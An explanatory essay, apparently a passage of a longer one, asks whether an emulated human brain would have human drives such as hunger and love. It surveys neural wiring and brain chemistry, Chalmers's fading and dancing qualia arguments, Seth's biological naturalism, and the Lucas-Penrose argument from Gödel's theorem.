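# Would an Emulated Human Brain Have Human Drives? Neural Wiring, Brain Chemistry and the Quantum Objection

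## What brain emulation would copy, and what drives and moods are

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular brain as software. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the basic idea as scanning the structure of one brain in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model so that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal.

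Suppose a woman with two young children dies, technicians preserve and scan her brain, and an operator starts the model in a simulated room. Is she hungry? Is she afraid of dying again, and does she still love her children? Much of the dispute about emulated drives depends on what the model's builders chose to copy. A program contains no dopamine, but it can store a number for the amount of dopamine around a cell and a rule for how that amount changes the cell's behaviour. A given model may or may not include such numbers. It is therefore too quick to conclude that a faithful model would want what she wanted because her wants were copied, or that it couldn't feel hunger or fear because these depend on chemicals in the brain and blood that a computer lacks.

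### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science, where it means running one machine's low-level operations on another. Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that also reproduces the internal causal processes that produce those results, at some chosen level of detail.

They give a stricter version in symbols. Let a system have a state x that changes by a rule f under inputs I, and let it produce outputs O by a rule g:

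x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with rules F and G, simulates the first if, given nearly the same starting state and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same as the first system's rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This relabelling means a computer can emulate a brain even if the numbers in its memory do not resemble one, provided that each relevant brain state has a counterpart in the computer and the counterparts follow one another in the same way.

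This definition is hard for a brain emulation to meet, because even a network of three neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny error in the starting state grows until the copy behaves differently from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy then does something the original might have done. This standard seems right for drives, since the woman's copy needs to get hungry in the circumstances in which she would have, but not at the exact same minute.

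*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same distinction and illustrates it with a large language model, a program that learns to continue text, trained on one person's diary. The program convincingly reproduces the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up a plausible one. A true emulation would retrieve the memory from the copied trace or report that there was none. The program can't do this because a diary contains far too little information to work out the state of the writer's brain, and many different inner workings could have produced the same pages.

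The example also applies to drives. If the diarist spent a year complaining about a diet, the language model will complain convincingly about hunger too, even though nothing inside it has to build up the way hunger does between meals.

### Wiring and chemistry

A neuron is a cell that collects electrical signals and fires a brief pulse once they pass a threshold. At a synapse, the contact between two neurons, the pulse usually releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu et al., 2026), a paper on brain simulation at human scale, uses figures of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, so each neuron connects to a few thousand others.

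The connectome is the map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. Researchers make one by slicing preserved tissue into sections tens of nanometres thick, photographing each section under an electron microscope and tracing every fibre from one picture to the next. According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, such a map does not show how strong the signal at a synapse is, how the synapse changes with learning, or what happens when a dose of octopamine enters the system.

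Neuromodulators are chemicals such as dopamine, serotonin, the neuropeptides and, in insects, octopamine. They change how neurons respond, often for seconds to hours, so the same wiring can produce different behaviour at different times. Some also drift far enough to reach cells that have no synapse with the cell that released them. Sandberg and Bostrom cite simulations in which dopamine from a single release remained detectable up to 20 micrometres away. In 2008 they counted more than 200 known neuromodulators, with the number still rising, and thought it probably crucial to model all of their interactions because neuromodulators are known to affect mood, learning, perception and consciousness.

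Hormones travel further, in the blood, and some of them act on the brain, such as testosterone and leptin, which fat tissue releases. The roadmap treats the body as a chemical environment for the brain. People don't notice most of this environment until it acts on a region such as the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain, and they feel hungry or thirsty. The roadmap estimates that modelling this environment would take little computation compared with modelling the brain itself. It puts the body's small molecules at about 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, whose amounts mostly change over seconds or longer.

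A scan of dead tissue also cannot show which neuromodulators were acting at the instant it captures, as Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*. A scan that also labels molecules could show the receptors, the transporters and the machinery that makes the chemicals, and a modeller might use these to estimate how the cells would respond in different chemical states. For the woman in the example, this suggests that a good enough scan could preserve a tendency to low spirits but not the fact that she was low that afternoon. Present methods cannot capture even the tendency, because turning molecular images into numbers a model could use would take large datasets from tissue in which researchers had both recorded the activity and mapped the molecules. Kording and colleagues say that those data do not yet exist.

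### Drives, moods and felt states

A drive is an internal state, such as hunger, fear or the wish for company, that makes some outcomes worth seeking or avoiding. A mood, such as low spirits or irritability, lasts longer and has no single object. It biases many perceptions and choices at once, so that dinner looks less inviting and a friend's remark sounds colder. A felt state is what an experience is like for whoever has it, as distinct from its effect on behaviour. Hunger is a drive insofar as it makes someone look for food, while the gnawing sensation that comes with it is a felt state.

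The question "is the copy hungry?" therefore combines three questions. The first is whether she acts hungry, looking for food and growing short-tempered when there is none. The second is whether that behaviour has the same internal causes as it had in the original. The third is whether she feels hunger. Answering one does not settle the others. For example, a character in a computer game may look for food whenever a counter runs down, but few people would say it has a human appetite, let alone that it feels hungry.

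Sandberg and Bostrom draw similar distinctions in their success criteria for emulation. The lowest are milestones: an inventory of the brain's parts (1a), a complete scan (1b) and a database that combines the two (2). A functional brain emulation (3) shows activity typical of a brain, for instance slow-wave sleep. A species-generic emulation (4) produces the full range of human behaviour and learning, and an individual brain emulation (5) resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. The last three are a copy that can fill a person's social role, in the limiting case without acquaintances noticing any difference (6a), a copy with the same kind of subjective experience (6b), and a copy that counts as the same person or as that person's survivor (6c).

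The question about behaviour belongs with level 6a, the one about internal causes with level 5, and the one about feeling with level 6b. Generally human hunger and fear should already appear at level 4, but love for these two children requires level 5 because it depends on memories that no other brain has.

Sandberg and Bostrom do not examine criteria 6a, 6b and 6c, which they consider poorly understood and hard to test, and they say it is not obvious how these relate to the other criteria. They note that everything up to 6a seems to need no strong metaphysical assumption, whereas 6b assumes that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials, a view called multiple realizability. An experiment on a brain can therefore give fairly direct evidence of what a copy would do and why, but much less direct evidence of what it would feel.

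### How much detail a copy needs

The roadmap sorts possible models into eleven levels, adapted from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. From level 4 onwards, each level includes the previous one and adds to it.

| Level | What the model represents | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information and its processing, described at a high level | None |
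| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole regions as functional units, and the links between them | None |
| 3. Analog network population model | Groups of neurons, with activity averaged over time | None |
| 4. Spiking neural network | The firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses | Only through effects on firing and synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in the parts of each cell | Ion concentrations and modulation states |
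| 6. Metabolome | Amounts of metabolites and neurotransmitters in each compartment | Explicit |
| 7. Proteome | Amounts of proteins and levels of gene expression | Explicit |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins join together | Explicit |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where the complexes sit inside the cell | Explicit |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of each molecule | Explicit |
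| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | Explicit |

In an informal poll on what resolution an emulation would need, the workshop participants' answers centred on levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two others thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. Fiala thought that level 4 was the coarsest level that could capture what is specific to an individual brain, and that fully accounting for the contribution of ion channels and proteins probably requires level 6 or finer. The poll is weak evidence about the resolution an emulation needs, because it recorded the opinions of a small invited group nearly two decades ago.

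This range is awkward for drives and moods because brain chemistry enters partway through it. A level 4 model does not explicitly represent dopamine or serotonin. A level 5 model can represent their effect on a cell as a modulation state, but only a level 6 model tracks how much of a transmitter is present. Two people who both accept "levels 4 to 6" may therefore disagree completely about whether an emulation includes brain chemistry.

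Later definitions tend to include it. Zanichelli and colleagues' requirements for a "minimal brain emulation", set out in a table, include interacting neuromodulation systems with feedback, an accurate connectome, and connections that grow and disappear. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, written for lay readers, has a similar list and adds a virtual body.

The roadmap also lists the project's assumptions, three of which matter most for drives. Computability is the assumption that an ordinary computer could in principle calculate the brain's activity, or at least all of it that affects behaviour. The physicist Roger Penrose denies that human thought is computable. Scale separation is the assumption that somewhere between single atoms and the whole brain there is a level below which detail does not affect what happens above, so a model can leave it out. Brain-centredness is the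 assumption that accurate behaviour requires modelling the brain and some parts of the body, but not the entire body.

Hunger is a problem for brain-centredness because some of its causes lie outside the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's design therefore includes a body simulator that runs beside the brain model and may send it information such as the glucose level. If a builder left that signal out, or held it at a constant healthy value, the woman's appetite would change even though her emulated brain had not been altered.

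### What researchers have built so far

As of early December 2026, nobody has emulated a mammalian brain, so every claim about an emulated person is inferred from living brains, models of small nervous systems or philosophical argument.

Even the available wiring maps fall far short of what emulating a human brain would require. Zanichelli and colleagues found complete synapse-level connectomes only for small animals. The largest dense reconstruction from a mouse covered a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. Researchers had also mapped a human sample of roughly the same volume, but had fully checked only 104 of its some 16,000 cells.

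Brain simulations have grown much faster than brain maps, and their headline numbers can mislead. In 2024 a group at Fudan University ran a model with as many neurons as a human brain, simulating about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120th of natural speed. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the group extrapolated the model's wiring from an MRI scan of one of its researchers. The model was a scanned person running in software only in a very loose sense, because the scan was far too coarse to show a single cell and could not have captured anything that this person in particular wanted or feared.

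The 2026 simulation by Feng and colleagues, run on a Chinese supercomputer, reached the scale of a human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. They distributed the neurons according to local grey matter volume, estimated the links between regions from diffusion imaging, and drew the synapse strengths at random, so the simulation holds no person's memories. Its synapses do not change with experience. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku that has nearly ten million neurons in more biological detail, but it covers only the mouse's cortex and so omits the hypothalamus. Its builders worked from databases of cell types and connections rather than copying one animal's brain.

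Two recent projects use the phrase "digital twin", which is easy to mistake for emulation. Stanford University announced one in November 2026 and plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, The Transmitter reports in *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). A month later the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Claude Opus 5 接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体*, covered a claim by Exin, a San Francisco start-up that had connected an AI agent to a single live mouse for three nights. The agent repeatedly chose sights and sounds, predicted the mouse's response and revised its model after comparing the prediction with the result, completing 2,185 rounds on the third night. The company's chief executive concedes that individual responses and unfamiliar stimuli remain hard to predict, and the work has not been peer reviewed. Both projects fit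 a model to recordings, so they are simulations, closer to the diary example than to a copied brain.

In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems put a model of a fruit fly's brain into a virtual body. Its next goal is a mouse, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, but adding neurons would supply only part of what is missing. Schons says any viable emulation must include the wiring, the activity of the neurons, how that activity changes the wiring, and modulatory systems such as hormones. He knows of no existing model that has them all.

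## The philosophical argument that a faithful copy keeps its drives

With no emulated mammal to observe, the case that an emulated person would have human drives starts from a philosophical argument:

1. Physical states of the brain, its chemistry included, produce drives and moods.
2. A computer can calculate those states and the way each leads to the next.
3. The emulation reproduces them in enough detail to include everything that drives depend on.
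4. The emulation receives the same inputs as the original, including signals from the body.
5. Therefore the emulation has the same drives as the original, in the functional sense.

The copy is hungry in the functional sense if it has a state that plays the same role hunger played in the woman from the earlier example. Her hunger grew between meals, made food more inviting, shortened her temper and subsided after she ate. This definition leaves open whether the copy feels anything.

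In the earlier notation, the state x of her brain, which includes the amounts of dopamine and leptin, changes by the rule f, and the copy's state X changes by the rule F. The relabelling h turns each state of her brain into the corresponding state of the copy, which starts at X(0) = h(x(0)). Premise 3 is that F(I, h(x)) = h(f(I, x)) for every state the brain can reach, and premise 4 is that both receive the same inputs I. So X(1) = h(x(1)), then X(2) = h(x(2)), and so on for as long as the inputs match. Whatever sequence of states made up her hunger therefore has a counterpart in the copy with the same consequences. In practice, noise and chaos allow only the looser match described earlier.

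Felt states need a further premise:

6. The same organisation yields the same experience in any material.

If that is also true, the copy's hunger feels the way hers did. Someone can accept the first five lines but reject the sixth, as several of the opponents below do. Sandberg and Bostrom note that emulation doesn't require physicalism, the view that everything depends on the physical.

Penrose rejects premise 2 outright, and the next section covers his argument. The neuroscientist Anil Seth raises a milder worry in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He points out that digital computers can only approximate continuous or random processes, and that brains are full of both. For functional drives, an approximation seems good enough if its errors are no larger than the brain's own noise.

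### Is the conclusion true by definition?

An emulation must copy the brain's relevant properties, and Sandberg and Bostrom call identifying those properties a crucial issue. If "relevant" means "whatever drives depend on", then a copy without hunger is not faithful, and the claim that faithful copies keep their drives is true by definition. We can't use that claim to determine whether a particular machine has drives.

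The claim that a faithful copy keeps its drives can be tested once someone specifies in advance how much detail the copy includes. For example, a model of a person's firing neurons and synapses, with no explicit chemistry, might well not get hungry. An experimenter could check by withholding simulated food.

Whether a brain can be emulated at a level of detail that computers can handle depends on how the brain works. Sandberg and Bostrom contrast lasers with turbulent fluids. A model can predict how a laser's light grows and decays without following the atoms, but predicting the large-scale flow of a turbulent fluid requires simulating the small-scale flow too. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so small disturbances in a brain can sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. This counts against models that average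 over groups of neurons, but not against a model that includes every cell.

Seth describes a way to measure the same thing. A high-level description of a system is "closed" if knowing or changing the finer detail wouldn't help anyone predict or control what happens at the high level. Engineers build computers to have this property, but evolution had no reason to give it to brains. Seth cites the philosopher Rosa Cao's example of nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes, so an artificial neuron would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places. Seth also cites work suggesting that neurons sometimes fire to prevent a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, in which case a model without metabolism would get the firing wrong.

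*Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, the page for an interview with Seth, concludes that a complete simulation of the brain would have to simulate metabolism too. This makes premise 3 harder to satisfy but not false, since the roadmap's level 6 already includes metabolites. A later section covers experiments on small nervous systems, which could show how much of this detail behaviour needs.

Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, argues that an emulation of a specific person would drift from its original over time. That matters to anyone who hopes to survive as an emulation, but it matters less for drives, which don't require an exact match. Shores also suggests that emulation may need analog hardware, or that the randomness in neurons may be too wild for a complete emulation. Either would be a direct problem for premise 3 on a digital computer, but Shores treats both as questions that attempts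 at emulation could help answer.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

The usual defence of premise 6 is a thought experiment in which a brain becomes a machine in small steps. Shores retells the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 version. A surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, and a computer learns to imitate the top layer of her brain, then takes over from it. If she says she feels no different, the surgeon removes that layer and moves on to the next, until the whole brain is gone.

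Her report that she feels "no different" is weak evidence, because a program that does exactly what the missing layer did will make her say this whether or not her feelings have changed. The philosopher David Chalmers tries to address this problem by asking what kind of mistake she would be making if they had changed.

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) holds that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. A system's functional organisation consists of its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the others and on the inputs. The description must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Chalmers claims only that his principle applies under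 the actual laws of nature, and he accepts that one can imagine a silicon duplicate that feels nothing.

#### Fading qualia

The fading argument starts from the assumption that such a duplicate exists and is meant to show that this has implausible consequences. Chalmers imagines a series of systems between himself and his unfeeling silicon counterpart. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron, with tiny converters that turn electrical and chemical signals into digital form and back. In the next, chips replace two neighbouring neurons, and a digital link replaces the converters between them. Later systems have more and more chips, until no neurons remain. Every system in the series has the same organisation, so all of them behave as Chalmers would.

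Somewhere along the series, experience has to disappear. It might disappear all at once, so that replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules, eliminates a whole field of experience. Chalmers finds this very unlikely because no known fundamental law contains such a jump. Or experience might fade. For this case, he imagines Joe, who is halfway through the series and at a basketball game. Joe says that the players' uniforms are bright red and that his head is throbbing, but he experiences only tepid pink and the mildest of twinges. By the same reasoning, a woman halfway through the series would sincerely say that she was starving while feeling only slightly hungry.

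Joe is rational and attentive, but he is wrong about everything he is feeling. Some patients who have gone blind insist that they can see, but Chalmers attributes this to damage in how they form beliefs, which Joe doesn't have. Chalmers concludes that experience most likely doesn't fade, in which case the silicon duplicate is conscious.

The philosopher John Searle imagined another outcome, in a passage that Chalmers quotes. The patient notices that she is going blind and wants to cry out, but she hears her own voice calmly say that she sees a red object. Chalmers replies that her alarm could not arise, because a new belief or desire requires some change in how the brain is working, and the chips are assumed to have kept that the same.

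Seth reports two further objections. The philosopher Ned Block thinks the argument begs the question. If experience depends on the material, it will change as the chips go in, and a person's experience can change without the person noticing. Chalmers would say that this happens to people who are distracted or impaired, and Joe is neither. An attentive person's judgement is ordinarily reliable, but it is disputed whether it would still be reliable if half the person's brain were silicon, and there are no cases to check.

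The other objection, from Peter Godfrey-Smith and from Cao, is that no chip would do exactly what a neuron does, given the effects of metabolism, electromagnetic fields and fine timing. The half-replaced person would then behave differently, and there would be no reason to expect the same experience. Chalmers replies that his principle covers only systems that do share the organisation. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the principle is compatible with laws of nature that let only neurons and similar cells have the required organisation. The reply therefore protects premise 6 but somewhat weakens its support for emulation, because the premise could be true even if no computer ever satisfied its condition.

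#### Dancing qualia

The fading argument doesn't rule out a copy that has experiences, but the wrong ones, such as seeing blue where the original saw red. For this case, Chalmers imagines replacing a person's brain with silicon a tenth at a time. Ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least one step must make a noticeable difference. He then imagines installing the silicon circuit for that step in the person's head, beside the neurons it imitates, with a switch to change between them.

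Flipping the switch changes the person's experience from red towards blue, and flipping it again changes it back. The organisation is the same in both positions, so the person keeps talking and notices nothing, even while staring attentively at an apple. Chalmers finds this harder to accept than Joe's mistakes. He adds that the molecules in everyone's neurons change all the time while the neurons keep doing the same job. If such details affected experience, the colours everyone sees might be changing now without anyone noticing.

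Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, say that the argument equivocates, or shifts between two senses of a term. Chalmers himself concedes some gaps. Two circuits that run at different speeds can't simply trade places, so he would slow one down or speed the other up for the test. That leaves open the possibility that speed alone alters experience, though he thinks this unlikely. The gap matters here because an emulation could run much faster or slower than a brain.

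He also concedes that experiences outside a person's attention might change unnoticed, though he thinks it would be odd if they differed in this way from experiences the person attends to. This gap in the argument seems bigger for moods than for colours or hunger pangs, because people can be irritable all day without attending to their mood.

Performing the experiment wouldn't settle much, because the switch makes no difference to what the subject says. Chalmers and his opponents both predict that the subject would report a constant red, though Chalmers thinks this evidence for his view would be hard to dispute.

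An emulation also differs from a head full of chips, because its processors work through a long list of simulated neurons. Chalmers connects the two cases by imagining tiny people in place of the neurons. They gradually take over one another's jobs and keep written records, until one person does everything with marks on paper. He thinks the experience would survive as long as the causal organisation did, and that it would belong to the whole system, not to that person.

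### Simulated storms and real processors

Searle compared simulated minds to simulated storms, which don't make anyone wet. Seth makes the same comparison and explains when it works. Rain and digestion consist partly of particular materials, water and food, so a computation can't produce them. A simulation is sure to produce the real thing only when computation is enough for that thing, and the two sides dispute whether it is enough for consciousness.

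A comment on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the standard counterexample of a simulated calculator, which really does add. Hunger in the functional sense seems more like the calculator than a simulated storm. A simulated thermostat will keep a real room warm if someone connects it to a heater, and simulated hunger would make a robot, or a body in a virtual kitchen, look for food. Simulated soup would raise the simulated glucose level and end the search, though it would not nourish a physical body.

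Seth similarly grants that an accurate enough simulation of intelligence may count as real intelligence, because intelligence concerns what a system does. The same reasoning should cover functional drives, which also concern what a state does. Searle's imaginary patient likewise keeps her outward behaviour while her experience fades away. The storm comparison is therefore an objection to premise 6, but not to the claim that a faithful copy keeps its functional drives.

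Some defenders of emulation answer that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person. Seth replies that this assumes the simulated person can feel anything, which is the point in dispute.

Premise 6 is false for another reason under integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness. As Seth notes, the theory ties consciousness to a system's cause-and-effect structure rather than its functional organisation. That structure is the way the system's physical parts act on one another. Neurons in a brain act on each other directly, but in an ordinary computer the simulated neurons are entries in memory, which the same few circuits update in turn, much as they would update a spreadsheet.

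Supporters of the theory conclude that a conventional digital computer has almost no consciousness, even while it runs a perfect emulation of a human brain. On this view, the woman's copy would search the kitchen, snap at people and say she was famished, but would feel almost nothing. This conclusion depends on the hardware, so it might not apply to a machine whose physical parts interacted as neurons do. Anyone who accepts it also has to accept that two systems with the same organisation can have very different experiences, which Chalmers's two arguments are meant to make implausible.

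### Seth's case for living matter

Seth uses "biological naturalism" to mean the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. His version starts with the brain's control of the body, which is closely related to drives. He thinks the brain guesses what is causing its sensory signals and then corrects the guess. When the signals come from inside the body, the brain uses its guesses mainly to control the body, by predicting a healthy state and acting to bring it about. Seth suggests that emotions and moods depend on this process, which would help explain why they feel good or bad while sights appear as objects in space.

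He then extends the idea to single cells, which constantly rebuild their own parts and maintain their own boundaries. A computer does neither. An emulation could accurately model a cell repairing itself, but running the model would not make the chips repair themselves. Seth presents this as a reason for doubt, not a proof. He leaves open the possibility that something not made of carbon could be alive in the relevant sense, and so conscious.

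This part of Seth's case concerns only feeling. His doubts about silicon go further, because he allows that some biological abilities might never be adequately simulated. If a drive were among them, premise 3 would fail and the copy would lack the drive in the functional sense too. Seth names no such drive. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* treats this doubt about simulation as a distinct "flavor" of biological naturalism, on which familiar computers lack some kind or degree of functional sophistication that consciousness needs.

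Commentators have criticized the theory on several grounds. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, agrees with Seth about biology but thinks he is wrong to build on prediction. A male funnel-web spider can live for years in his den, ambushing prey, and staying there keeps surprises low, but he must leave to mate. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea and never learn whether they timed it well, so better timing can't make their future sensations more predictable.

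Seth answered an older version of the objection by saying that living things must let some things change so that others stay the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't about keeping anything the same. If he is right, Seth's account of feeling fits hunger and thirst better than it fits lust or a mother's love for her children, yet an emulated person would have to keep all of these drives.

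In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that many of the properties on Seth's list may not be unique to life. Engineers already use predictive processing in AI systems and build chips that run in continuous time. A biological naturalist must then either count some machines as alive or keep switching to properties that machines don't yet have. Kleiner avoids this by defining biological naturalism as the claim that no formal description captures what conscious organisms have in common. An emulation runs a formal description, so under this definition its program could not make it conscious. But the definition alone gives no reason to think that biological naturalism is true.

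Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, argues that no one is likely to set convincing limits on what consciousness can be made of, given hybrids of evolved and engineered material and the unexpected abilities of very simple systems. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, contrasts a prize-winning essay by Seth with one by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google, who argue that "life is inherently computational". If they are right, tying feeling to life would not by itself rule out a feeling computer.

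### Mandelbaum's doubts about the drive itself

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum goes further than these critics by doubting that a copy would behave like the original. In *Everything and More* (2022), he argues that copying someone's connectome wouldn't copy their psychology, because a wiring map leaves out neuromodulators and hormones. Doctors prescribe drugs that act on serotonin to change how people feel, and a sedative can make someone tranquil, probably without altering any connections. An upload made from wiring alone might be "a sickly sloth" even if the original person was full of energy.

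He argues that this leaves two options. One is that the mind does depend on functional organisation, but at a level below the neuron, perhaps far below it. A copy would then need much more data than enthusiasts expect, possibly more than anyone could ever collect or compute. The other is the biological theory of consciousness, which Block defends and which ties experience to the brain's particular machinery.

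Block's evidence includes an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. If a cue given after the letters vanish picks out one row, they can report three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can report only three or four of the twelve. They seem to have seen more than they could report, and Block infers that being conscious of something must involve more than having it available for report and reasoning. If so, a copy could match everything a person says about her hunger and still differ in how the hunger feels. The interpretation of the experiment remains controversial, and Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is still a serious possibility, not that it is true.

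Mandelbaum then argues that if uploads felt nothing, they might also have no drives. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, and being motivated is partly unpleasant. Without desires, uploads might not even have beliefs, because on many theories a belief is partly defined by how it combines with desires to produce action. He suspects that such uploads would be giant calculators that nobody knew how to motivate.

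His point about wiring looks right, but premise 3 requires more than wiring, and a copy at the roadmap's levels 5 or 6 would include serotonin. He is less worried about the body, and regards adding inputs, outputs and some objects to interact with as a small obstacle compared with copying the brain. But how far wanting depends on the body is partly an empirical question, which a later section covers.

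The step from no feeling to no motivation is harder to defend. Suppose a copy satisfies premises 1 to 4 and feels nothing. Its simulated motor neurons still fire when the woman's would have fired, so it gets up and goes to the fridge. Someone may decline to call this "wanting" because they think real wanting has to feel like something, but the copy will still eat. If a copy just sat there, its builders must have left out something that affects behaviour, so premise 3 would be false of it.

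## Penrose's argument that human thought is not computable

Penrose rejects premise 2, that a computer can calculate the brain's states and the way each leads to the next. *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers, 1995) lists the four positions Penrose distinguishes on computation and awareness. Position A is that running the right computation is enough for awareness. B is that a computer could imitate everything a brain does without being aware, which is roughly Searle's view. D is that science can't explain awareness at all. Penrose holds C, that the brain's physical activity produces awareness and no computer could even imitate that activity properly. His objection therefore applies to behaviour as well as feeling. If he is right, the woman's copy would sooner or later do something that she wouldn't have done.

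Penrose argues from a theorem of mathematical logic that mathematicians can do something no computer can. He then looks for physics that would let a brain do it.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms (starting assumptions) and rules for deriving further statements from them, all precise enough that a computer could check every step. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite, and sound if everything it proves is true. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of a moderate amount of arithmetic leaves at least one true arithmetical statement unproved.

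Gödel coded statements about proofs as statements about numbers. This let him construct an arithmetical sentence, G, that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, then G would be false, and a sound system doesn't prove falsehoods. So a sound system can't prove G, which means G is true. With more care, the same reasoning works for a system that is merely consistent. Gödel's second theorem says that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If it could, it could also prove G by the same reasoning.

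Penrose prefers a version due to the mathematician Alan Turing, which concerns programs that never stop. A program told to stop when it finds an odd number divisible by two will run forever, and anyone can see why. Other cases need a proof. Write C_q(n) for program number q running on the input n, and suppose that A is a reliable procedure for recognising programs that run forever. Given q and n, A stops only if C_q(n) never stops. Now give A the same number twice. A(n, n) depends on one number, so it is itself one of the programs on the list, say number k:

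A(n, n) = C_k(n), and so, when n = k, A(k, k) = C_k(k).

A(k, k) and C_k(k) are the same computation. If A(k, k) stopped, C_k(k) would never stop, which is a contradiction, so the computation never stops. A therefore can't establish that C_k(k) never stops, but a person who knows that A is reliable can.

### Lucas's argument and the problem of consistency

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, used the theorem to argue that no machine is a complete model of the mind. He holds that every machine is a formal system in physical form, so any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic can't produce some formula as true, though we can see that it is. Adding the missing formula to the machine doesn't help, he argues, because the result is a different machine with its own missing formula.

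The argument is weak because we can see that G is true only if we know that the system is consistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection with Lucas in conversation before the paper appeared. If people are machines, Gödel's second theorem suggests that they can't prove their own consistency, and so can't see that their own G is true. Putnam also suggested that people might simply be inconsistent machines, to which the theorem doesn't apply.

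Lucas replied that people's inconsistencies are mistakes, which they usually drop once they notice them. He added that in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, whereas people don't believe just anything, for instance that they live on Mars. But the same would be true of a machine whose inconsistency lay so deep that it never came up. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf separately objected that constructing G for a system requires a good understanding of how the system works, and whatever system a brain implements may be too complicated for anyone to understand that well.

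Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) used an argument close to Lucas's. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he drew a more careful conclusion, that mathematicians don't find out what is true by following an algorithm they can know to be sound. Chalmers thinks this is correct. Even if it is, our brains could still follow a sound algorithm that we can't recognise as sound.

Penrose (1996), in a reply to critics, calls this logically possible but far-fetched. Such an algorithm would have to settle questions that the standard axioms of set theory cannot, and that ability did not help our ancestors survive. He thinks natural selection favoured a general, non-computable capacity to understand. But a general capacity to reason would have been useful to our ancestors whether or not it was computable, and mathematics could have been a by-product.

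Penrose also argued in the 1994 book that we would be able to check such an algorithm, because mathematicians wouldn't rely on rules they found dubious. Chalmers answers that a simulated brain wouldn't look like a list of axioms and rules. It would take in a statement, process it and eventually output "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the brain itself. Ordinary perception supports his answer, since people recognise faces reliably without knowing what procedure their brains use or being able to prove that it works.

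### The new argument of 1994

Penrose complained that almost every reviewer, Putnam included, had missed the book's central new argument. Chalmers had not, and his simplified version runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning, or "I am F" for short.
2. I know that I am sound, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F plus the assumption "I am F".
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true.
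4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove that sentence.
5. But I have just derived it from F and the assumption that I am F, which is all that F′ contains.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whichever system F is.

This argument doesn't require anyone to inspect F and see that it is sound, so the objection about complexity no longer applies. Chalmers instead objects to the claim in step 2 that I know I am sound. Building on a suggestion from Daryl McCullough, another of the nine critics, he shows that this claim leads to a contradiction by itself, using the sentence H, "I do not believe H". If I believed H, I would notice that I believed it and also accept that I didn't, so my beliefs would be contradictory. I am certain that they aren't, so I conclude that I don't believe H. But that conclusion is H, so I have proved H and now believe it. This contradiction arises for any reasoner who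 is certain of being consistent, computer or not, so it can't show that we aren't computers.

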